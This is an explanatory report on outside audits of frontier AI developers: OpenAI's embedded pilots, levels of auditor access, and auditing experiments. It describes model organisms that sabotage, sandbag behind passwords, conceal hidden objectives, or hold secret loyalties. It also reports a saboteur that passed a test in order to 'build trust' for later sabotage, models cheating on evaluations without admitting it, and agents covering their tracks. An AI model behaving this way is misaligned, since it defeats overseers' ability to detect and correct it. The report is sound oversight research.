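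Brundage and colleagues think audits should take this wider view because risk arises from how digital systems, computing hardware and governance interact. For example, a model might pass its tests and have working filters, but weak security could let someone steal it and run it without the filters. They list four kinds of risk for auditors to cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They say a single audit can concentrate on one area, provided the audits together leave no major gap.

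### The four assurance levels

An audit can cover a whole company and still be shallow, if the auditor mostly repeats what the company said. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose therefore differ in how much the auditor takes on trust, as well as in how much of the company it examines. (Financial auditors draw a comparable line between reasonable and limited assurance.)

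- **AAL-1.** The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as the baseline for frontier AI in general.
- **AAL-2.** The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and takes a more holistic view of risks across the company. This is their near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
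- **AAL-3.** The auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and assesses the full range of relevant systems, organisational processes and risks.
- **AAL-4.** The auditor can, in addition, rule out materially significant deception by the company.

Suppose a developer claims that its monitor checked every action by its internal agents last year. An auditor near the bottom of the scale might read the developer's summary and a sample of logs that the developer picked. With more access, the auditor could draw its own sample and question the engineers who run the monitor. To rule out deception, it would have to show that the logs are complete, meaning that no agents ran on machines the monitor didn't cover. That requires reliable knowledge of what all the company's hardware was doing, which nobody has a practical way to get. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically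 or organisationally feasible, and want developers and auditors to begin with pilots.

They put the highest level reached in practice at AAL-1, but they published in January 2026, before any of the embedded engagements. Those engagements have probably raised it. Auditors now read unreleased models' raw reasoning and question staff, the sort of access AAL-2 calls for. But AAL-2 also calls for a view of the whole company, so OpenAI's pilots look more like AAL-1 audits with unusually good access.

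### OpenAI's four pilots compared

The four pilots in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* differ a good deal in what the auditors will examine and for how long.

| Auditor | Question | Duration | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards detect it? | Four months | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
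| METR | What misaligned behaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including any that its tests and monitors missed? | A first phase, defined by the run | No other runs; a wider study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations? | Six weeks from early December | Selected evaluations; nothing yet on how results affect releases |
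| Goodfire | What do models' internals show about problems during training? | A continuing collaboration | Boundaries vague |

METR has the narrowest scope, a single run, but the most freedom within it. It can sample checkpoints, read records of the model's attempts at tasks, and review what OpenAI's monitors flagged. Choosing the largest run makes sense because that is presumably where OpenAI spent most on making a model more capable. But whether METR finds a little misbehaviour or a lot, readers can't tell from one run how much occurred in smaller or earlier ones.

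Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests rather than the models themselves. OpenAI applies these tests in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, and Transluce will look in particular at whether they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). *How we measure alignment*, which OpenAI published on 3 December, gives an idea of the tests. They cover agents that get around restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI says it often writes a test after identifying a failure, so a reviewer of coverage would want to look for failures that OpenAI has not yet noticed.

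A quality reviewer would want to know whether the scores predict how models behave in real use. OpenAI's own evidence on this is mixed. In a recent OpenAI study, models that think a lot about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what one would expect. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in production, so the tests had some value for comparing models, but they are less useful for estimating how often a model will misbehave.

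A favourable report from Transluce would therefore be evidence that OpenAI's tests work well. It would be weaker evidence of how aligned the models are, especially since Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal. It also wouldn't show whether anybody acts on the test results, so OpenAI could ignore them and still get a good report. OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information about how test results inform release decisions.

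Goodfire's scope is the hardest to evaluate. It includes a promise of "deep access" to OpenAI's internal models and systems, and Mother Jones reasonably asks what that means. Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs, and the scope contains no claim that its findings could support or refute. That may suit OpenAI's researchers, but outsiders won't be able to tell from whatever Goodfire publishes whether OpenAI passed.

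Even if several narrow audits can add up to a broad one, these four leave much of that broader scope uncovered. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Nearly all of that falls under unintended behaviour, one of the four kinds of risk that Brundage and colleagues list. Nobody in this phase is assigned to check how well OpenAI protects its models from theft, how often customers misuse them, or whether ChatGPT harms vulnerable people. The focus is defensible after the Hugging Face breach, but citing the pilots as evidence that OpenAI is safe in general would be overreaching.

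### What METR had asked to do

METR published its own view of what an outside investigator should study in October, a month before OpenAI's announcement. METR has three proposals, each built around one question about how a developer uses AI internally:

1. On alignment, it would analyse the developer's internal incidents, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.
2. On control, it would analyse whether the developer's internal agents could do serious harm and get away with it.
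3. On AI research and development, it would analyse how much AI automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company.

The second half of the alignment question matters because a developer that sees bad behaviour in training will usually train against it. The model may then stop behaving badly altogether, or it may stop only where the developer can see it. A chart of flagged incidents would look the same in both cases. METR might make some progress on telling them apart if it had checkpoints from throughout a single training run, for example by checking whether misbehaviour that disappeared from the monitoring records comes back under different conditions.

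The pilot falls short on the first half. Incidents happen across many models and projects, but the pilot's first phase excludes any outside the selected run. METR had given the Hugging Face breach as an example of what it wanted to analyse. OpenAI concedes the difference in a footnote, which says the pilot's scope is "less expansive" than METR's alignment proposal and that the proposal envisions a broad survey of misalignment.

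OpenAI's footnote covers only the alignment proposal. The second study of OpenAI's monitoring partly matches the control proposal. OpenAI says this study will be broader than the summer's exercise, but the two sides haven't settled its scope. None of the OpenAI pilots matches the third proposal. METR's November study of Anthropic was of that kind, but no auditor has published anything comparable about OpenAI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the Anthropic estimate applies to progress as measured by scores on well-specified tests. Even that broad question therefore had to be narrowed before anyone could answer it.

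### Whether OpenAI keeps its commitments

According to thezvi, no pilot checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and that complaint is nearly right. Apollo's claims are about what models do and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR will study how a model behaved during training, Transluce will study the tests, and Goodfire will help with debugging.

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI reported that it had slowed its reinforcement learning to improve safety, as Cotra notes. An auditor could check this against training schedules and records of computing use, but so far nobody has been asked to. METR will examine the largest reinforcement-learning run OpenAI has ever done, so it may well be close to the relevant records. However, its assignment is to look for misaligned behaviour by the model, not to check whether the company slowed down.

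The pilots more closely match the White House Accord's narrower promise of an outside check on controls, monitoring and detection. Apollo's fourth claim is partly about detection. METR's second study of monitoring would fit best, but it is the one without an agreed scope.

Cotra's argument partly defends OpenAI. If companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, the public may learn more from auditors studying the models directly than from a compliance review. This is persuasive for a claim such as "our models are aligned", but much less so for promises about procedure, such as testing a model before staff use it or slowing a training run, because an auditor could check those using dates and logs.

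OpenAI says this is only the beginning. It told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). ITPro also reports that OpenAI plans further embedded engagements. Starting small is reasonable with something new, and the planned follow-on with Transluce would bring release decisions into scope for the first time. But a compliance review would have been one of the easier places to start, because the methods are old, the sums of money and computing power are small, and OpenAI already knows what it has promised.

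Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired, wrote that embedded auditing will work only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". An employee can notice something worrying that nobody asked about and investigate it, while an auditor with a fixed scope may lack the records and time to do so. Auditors still need claims to test, or their reports will be hard to use. The next round of agreements could meet both needs by naming a few commitments that the auditor must check and reserving part of its time for questions it chooses after arriving.

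## Access to the model: what auditors can detect

An auditor can test a claim about a model only with the access the developer grants, which ranges from asking the model questions to reading the numbers it computes internally and the data it was trained on. More access lets an auditor try more methods, but in experiments since 2025 it has not always helped auditors find more.

### The levels of access

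Researchers describe an auditor's level of access with terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a system and studies the outputs. With white-box access, it can also inspect and change the system's internals, including the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text). Grey-box access is anything in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) added "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as training data and internal test results.

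"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" is the standard paper arguing that auditors need to do more than query a model. When it was published, outside auditors of the leading models could do little else. A language model accepts far too many inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures. Auditors who query a finished product also can't tell whether a behavior comes from the model or from the filters around it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

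*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit requires at least query access, because outputs are direct evidence of how the actual system behaves. Without it, auditors would only be reviewing paperwork. This is compatible with the view that query access alone is not enough, since auditors who had nothing else would miss a good deal.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives a finer list. The table shows how it classifies the main kinds of access.

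| Access | What the auditor can do | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send prompts and read the outputs | Black-box |
| Raw chain of thought | Read the model's unedited reasoning | Black-box |
| Versions without safeguards | Query a model that never learned to refuse, or switch off the filters | Black-box |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on the auditor's own examples | Grey-box, or white-box if the auditor also sets the training objective |
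| Internals | Read activations and related quantities, or change them | Grey-box or white-box, depending on how much |
| Checkpoints | Query versions saved during training | Black-box |
| Training data | Learn what the data contains, or search it | Separate, as "model information" |

Other authors define the access levels differently. Casper and colleagues include fine-tuning in white-box access, while Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, also include training data and development documents. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could do, because the term "white-box access" alone leaves this unclear.

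Developers have security reasons to limit auditors' access. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its design, and that a malicious evaluator could use a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests to plan a cyberattack. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, match six types of access against seven security risks, from theft of the model to accounts that stay open after the audit ends. But auditors rarely need their own copy of the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting them run any procedure on the model without being able to copy its weights, which permits nearly every white-box method.

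### The hidden-objective game

Researchers need a model with a known flaw to measure how much access helps auditors. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a language model about supposed biases in the automated grader used in its training, partly through invented documents, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model came to pursue whatever it believed the grader would reward. They then trained it to conceal this aim.

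*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data. The fourth could only query the model, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, trying unusual prompts, and reading the model's activations with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that a person can label.

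One team's failure is weak evidence that auditors need deep access, though it is often taken as proof. Teams differ in skill, and the successful teams had several advantages at once, so it is unclear from the result which advantage mattered most. Searching training data is also unusually useful when the data includes documents about the biases the model has learned to exploit.

AI agents can replay the game many times, which human teams can't do once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools found the objective in 13 percent of attempts. Single agents tended to fixate on early guesses. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and training-data search were key to finding the objective. This supports the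 case for deep access, although Anthropic had developed the agents on this game.

### Queries, reasoning and unguarded versions

Querying a model can be enough to detect sabotage if the model doesn't try to hide it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. They then ran a light form of Anthropic's usual pre-release audit. An automated auditor tested the models in conversation, and a researcher who didn't know which were saboteurs read its reports and some of the transcripts. The researcher correctly classified all five models within two hours.

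Working alone, the automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded incriminating conversations with the other two, including explicit statements of intent, but it lost this evidence when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of transcripts. An outside auditor would probably have found the job harder, because the saboteurs misbehaved mainly on Anthropic's internal tasks, and a tester has to know what those tasks look like to imitate them.

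Queries did much worse against a narrower and better-hidden flaw. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models that secretly favoured one person in certain circumstances and behaved normally otherwise. Five query-based techniques detected nothing when the auditor knew only that such a loyalty might exist, or even when the auditor knew the circumstances that triggered it. When the auditor knew whom the model favoured, which a real auditor would seldom know at the start, the best technique succeeded in 17 percent of attempts on one model, and most techniques did worse.

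The raw chain of thought can help auditors, particularly in distinguishing a model that can't do a task from one that is holding back. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models that reason about medical cases and had an AI auditor look for them. When querying the models, the auditor was more successful with those that more often used the bias openly in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79).

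A model's chain of thought doesn't always include what auditors need to know, though. In the summer of 2026, AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated at times, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). They often cheated without reasoning about it in the chain of thought, since models control how much reasoning they write at each step. Asking them afterwards didn't help much either, because they named their wrongdoing and called it wrong less than half the time.

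An auditor who can switch off a model's filters and query a version without refusal training can measure what the model is able to do and how much each safeguard contributes. Suppose an auditor asks a model how to grow a dangerous virus and gets no explanation. The model may be unable to explain it, it may have been trained to refuse, or a filter may have blocked the answer. The reason matters if someone later gets around the filter or steals the model. Even with this access, the measurements are reliable only if the model performs as well as it can on the test.

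### Training the model to reveal itself

A model could hide a dangerous ability by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could catch this. A red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. They identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly classified all three harmless models as sandbagging.

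The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly.

To find out how dangerous a model could be, an auditor doesn't need to prove that it was sandbagging. The auditor can train it briefly and then measure what it can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this for now, but caution that a model hiding its abilities for reasons of its own might resist training better than one set up to hide them until given a password. Their study had only ten models, counting a practice round, and one team of auditors, so they offer no statistical guarantees.

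Fine-tuning can also expose a tendency that prompts fail to trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, letting only a small share of its parameters change. A model that already has the tendency should learn the behaviour faster than one that doesn't.

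Researchers built five pairs of models, with a hidden flaw in one model of each pair. One flawed model, for example, left out warnings about obvious dangers when told that nobody would review its answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack brought out the flawed behavior about equally often in both models of a pair, so an auditor couldn't use them to identify the flawed one. Limited fine-tuning distinguished the flawed model from the other in all five pairs.

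The method also worked on a flaw that nobody had planted. The open-weight model Qwen3.6 sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Fine-tuning only 5 percent of the adjustable parameters produced 64 percent of the effect of fine-tuning them all. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search had failed to find in the model, the figure was zero. An auditor would still have to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, and would need another model or behaviour for comparison. Kane and colleagues haven't yet tried the method in a realistic audit.

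### When looking inside helps

*AuditBench* is the largest test of auditing tools so far. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator could chat with each model and use one extra tool. The investigator succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

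| Extra tool | Works through | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat only | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text | Queries | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side of a conversation | Queries | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answer | Queries | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | Queries | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | Internals | 22.3% |

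In the three best setups, a second AI model generated many varied prompts for the investigator. Without the second model, the same three techniques did no better than plain chat. The honesty adjustment made results worse because models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued them.

Some tools that read a model's internals helped with the models that were easiest to audit, averaging 46.9 percent success against 40.2 percent for chat alone. On the hardest group, they averaged 3.8 percentage points below chat. The investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with sparse autoencoders and 1 of 16 without them, but in 15 of 16 with each of two query-based tools.

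*AuditBench* shows that access helps an auditor little without the skill to use it. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that often ignored a useful tool or misread its output. One tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming puzzles, which was close to the hidden behaviour of cheating on test cases, but the investigator kept asking generic questions. A stronger investigator or a human specialist might do much better with the same access, so the results don't show that auditors can do without internals.

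Goyal and colleagues measured the effect of access more directly by training small detector networks with different amounts of access, data and computing power. One task was to spot lies told by four open-weight language models. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to the models' internals averaged 0.90, while those trained on only 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer reached 0.92. Access to more layers improved the score very little.

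With full access and all the data, these detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind, deeper access lowered the score, probably because it let the detectors learn the peculiarities of the training examples. An auditor faces the same difficulty, since it can't train a detector on a form of deception that nobody has seen yet.

How much access helps also depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. Goyal and colleagues found that more queries and computing power helped more than access to internals when measuring whether a simple classifier treats two groups alike, because this is measured from the outputs. Internals mattered most for detecting a dishonest developer, one that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to some other input. Detectors given only the final prediction did no better than guessing, but they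 improved when given more of the internals, presumably because a whole set of activations is harder to fake than one answer. This result is relevant to AAL-4, the assurance level that requires ruling out serious deception by the company. But the experiment used tiny classifiers with five inputs, which are much simpler than a frontier model.

### Checkpoints and training data

Auditors can detect a flaw more easily if they can compare the model with a version that lacks it. Real auditors seldom have an otherwise identical model without the flaw, and the nearest substitute is an earlier checkpoint. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which an AI agent that compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that relied on prompts. METR's pilot at OpenAI, in which METR can sample checkpoints from a very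 large training run, should show more clearly how much such comparisons reveal in practice.

Auditors who read the training data can find flaws that they would miss by querying the model. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor read 100 random samples from the data used to train their secretly loyal models and rate how worrying each one was. The monitor picked out planted examples even when these made up only about 3 percent of the data, though less precisely than at higher concentrations. If the planted share had been one in 100,000, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly have contained none, so auditors of a frontier model would need to search the data as well as sample it. A model can also learn bad behaviour from the rewards it gets in training, even if the training data contains no suspicious documents. An auditor would then need the records of what the model tried and how the grader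 scored it.

All these methods take time. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release, but SecureBio got only four, according to NPR. The AEF-1 standard says that at least 20 are often necessary. The auditors in the sandbagging game knew what kind of flaw they were looking for and had up to 240 person-hours in all, but still misjudged most of the models.

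### What a clean test proves

Suppose an auditor runs *n* tests and the model passes every one. If the model fails each test independently with probability *p*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*.

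| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | about 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | about 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | about 3 |

A thousand trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3,000 in a million. The true rate may well be zero, but if it were above this bound, the auditor would have had less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. To lower the bound below one in a million, an auditor needs about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in *n* trials raises the bound from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

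The same arithmetic applies to small experiments. Lamerton and Roger tried each query technique 30 times on each model, so even if none of the 30 attempts succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. In the audit for saboteurs, Anthropic's automated auditor generated about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. If all 2,100 had been clean and independent, the bound would have been 0.14 percent. If conversations with the same starting instruction tend to turn out the same way, the effective number of trials is closer to 700, and the bound would have been closer to 0.43 percent.

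The auditor also has to notice the failures that occur. If its methods catch only half of them, the bound doubles to about 6/*n*. An auditor that relied on models to admit their own cheating would catch even fewer, judging by AISI's results.

### When the bound doesn't apply

The bound holds only for the mix of cases that the auditor sampled. Lamerton and Roger's models showed their loyalty in about 70 percent of conversations that met the triggering conditions and almost never elsewhere. A million clean tests on ordinary conversations would bound the failure rate in those conversations at about three in a million, but would not bound the rate in conversations that met the triggering conditions. If the developer shares records of real use, drawing test cases from them makes the sample more like actual use, but customers will later use the model in new ways.

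Auditing is harder when a model can recognise a test, because it may behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. One of the saboteurs in Anthropic's game received an improper order to release an AI model. It refused, after reasoning that the order might be a test and that refusing could "build trust" and win it more freedom for real sabotage later. An auditor scoring only its actions would have counted this as a pass, and more passes of the same kind would have added no reassurance.

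In that case the written reasoning gave the model away. Auditors may not be able to rely on this for long, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic concedes in its risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that the tools for measuring this are imperfect. An auditor can't adjust the failure rate for test recognition without knowing how often models recognise tests.

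Finally, the model may change after the audit. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer may alter a model considerably in the last 20 business days before release, so a longer audit can describe a version that nobody will use. Brundage and colleagues add that changes to the surrounding software or to users' behaviour can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Even a small change to the model can matter. In the sandbagging game, one training example restored abilities that the models had been hiding. An auditor should therefore record which version it tested and which safeguards were on, and repeat at least some tests after each update.

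## Access to the company: auditors working on site

An auditor who only tests a model learns only how it behaves in those tests. The auditor also needs the company's records, and people who can explain them, to find out how staff have used the model inside the company, what went wrong and what managers did about it.

### What records and staff can add

Anthropic searched its own transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet during evaluations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test environment had a live connection by mistake, so the models had not deliberately broken out.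 An outside auditor could have queried the same models for months without learning this, because the fault was in the environment.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, the private evidence it received included existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Staff wrote the existing documents for their own use, so these are hard to tailor to an audit, but they may not address the auditor's questions. Written answers address those questions, but the company has time to choose the wording carefully. In an interview, the auditor can ask a follow-up question before anyone has prepared a reply.

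Internal messages would also show auditors what people said at the time. Suppose a developer postponed a safety test until after staff had started using a model. An auditor could get the dates from the test report and usage logs, but would probably need the messages to learn whether anybody objected and who overruled them.

Employees can also tell an auditor which records to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees "help you find your blind spots", according to NPR.

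Records also have gaps, as the investigation of the Hugging Face breach showed. METR and Redwood had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. There was also far too much to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

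The agents under investigation may also have tampered with the evidence. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks during the summer's incidents. In October, according to its *Updates*, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' actions as critical to security. An auditor on site can at least compare several kinds of record and ask the engineers who built the logs what the logs omit.

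### Anthropic's three tiers

In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Its three tiers, as Reuters describes them, go different distances towards that:

- **First tier:** evaluators carry out narrow investigations. SecureBio is here, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
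- **Second tier:** evaluators receive more information and have more freedom to publish. Reuters names nobody in this tier.
- **Third tier:** evaluators get employee-like access. METR has this.

Accenture's access is less clear. When Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership in September, it described embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's and being able to observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff. By mid-October it was describing its partnerships other than the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access. Accenture, the first company Anthropic named as an embedded evaluator, therefore apparently had less access than METR, which Anthropic named a month later.

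The six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. This could matter more than access to any particular system, because auditors can only request documents they know exist, and staff may mention others in conversation.

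METR has no access to three kinds of information: customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the design of the model). Withholding customer data protects people who never agreed to take part in an audit, but it makes it harder for METR to check Anthropic's account of how customers use or misuse its models. Lawyers often direct a company's response to a serious incident, so some of the frankest accounts of what went wrong may be privileged and therefore withheld.

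Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears that evaluators, who may also work for other companies, could leak it. It says it will generally try to share architectural information, after internal approval, when the stakes really justify it. The stakes will sometimes justify it, for example when a design would let a model do more of its reasoning in numbers instead of readable text. That would make the model harder to monitor, and an auditor would want to know about it before training began. Under this arrangement, Anthropic decides when to tell METR, and METR may not know enough to ask.

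### Working conditions at OpenAI

OpenAI first tried embedded access in the summer, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to attack the company's internal monitoring system. The researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk with some technical staff, according to Reuters. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. METR had already done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic and reported it in March.

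For the pilots announced in November, OpenAI gives each auditor what it thinks the evaluation needs. That can include checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with researchers and engineers. ITPro quotes OpenAI describing these as "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". For the first stage of its work, Apollo Research will get selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions during training, and behaviour that monitors flagged, according to the terms thezvi quotes. Transluce will get selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and their results, and documents from its safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough).

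OpenAI decides whether to give Apollo any further information, and can refuse on the grounds that providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. Each ground is reasonable in some cases, but the third is very broad, because much of what an auditor would want to see at an AI company is intellectual property.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Auditors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. A formal process for confirming what they learn informally affects what they can publish. None of the auditors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

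### How close this comes to "employee-like access"

Altman pledged in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. No employee at a large company sees everything, so the comparison has to specify a kind of employee. METR suggested a sensible standard in October: outside experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee "studying similar questions". The table applies that standard, based on what such an employee would normally have.

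| Item | An employee studying similar questions | OpenAI's embedded auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | A company laptop, usually portable | Company devices; in the summer exercise these had to stay on site |
| Models and checkpoints | Whatever the work requires | A selection agreed in advance |
| Code, data and monitoring records | Broad access within a field of work | The parts OpenAI considers relevant to each evaluation |
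| Colleagues | Almost anyone willing to talk | For Apollo and Transluce, people OpenAI has approved |
| Internal messages | Slack | No Slack |
| Time | Open-ended | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| Requests for more | Ask a colleague or manager | OpenAI decides |

The auditors' access is closest to an employee's when it comes to technical material. METR can sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which many of the company's staff presumably can't do. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, the ones most important for assessing safety claims.

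The pilots fall furthest short on access to employees and internal messages. Von Arx thinks only two of the four auditors are allowed to talk to employees at all. She asks readers to imagine being an employee "only being allowed to talk about company information with whitelisted coworkers" and having no Slack. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn argue, in posts that thezvi collected, that these conditions make it easy for the company to hide things.

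OpenAI correctly replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and Anthropic said much the same in September. But Anthropic had published its terms with METR a month before OpenAI announced its pilots, so OpenAI chose narrower access even though it had a working example of broader access.

A better defence is that the access suits the assignments. Transluce doesn't need to read Slack to judge whether a test for deception is any good. Messages and unplanned conversations would help most in studying how OpenAI's managers make decisions, which none of the pilots examines. However, Altman's promise was about access in general.

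The rule about unapproved staff has a drawback even for narrow assignments. An engineer who isn't on the list and believes that a monitor missed something can't discuss it with Apollo in confidence, because OpenAI will learn of the approach early on. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, another safety researcher, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

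Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he described a meeting with the head of safety, after which a guard took his badge and walked him out. He wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him was the way he had communicated with METR. OpenAI gave this reason orally, put nothing in writing, and didn't tell him what he had said or done wrong, or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak believes the real reason was that he had been warning for months that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

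Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him in his exit call that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the three researchers wrote in their joint letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

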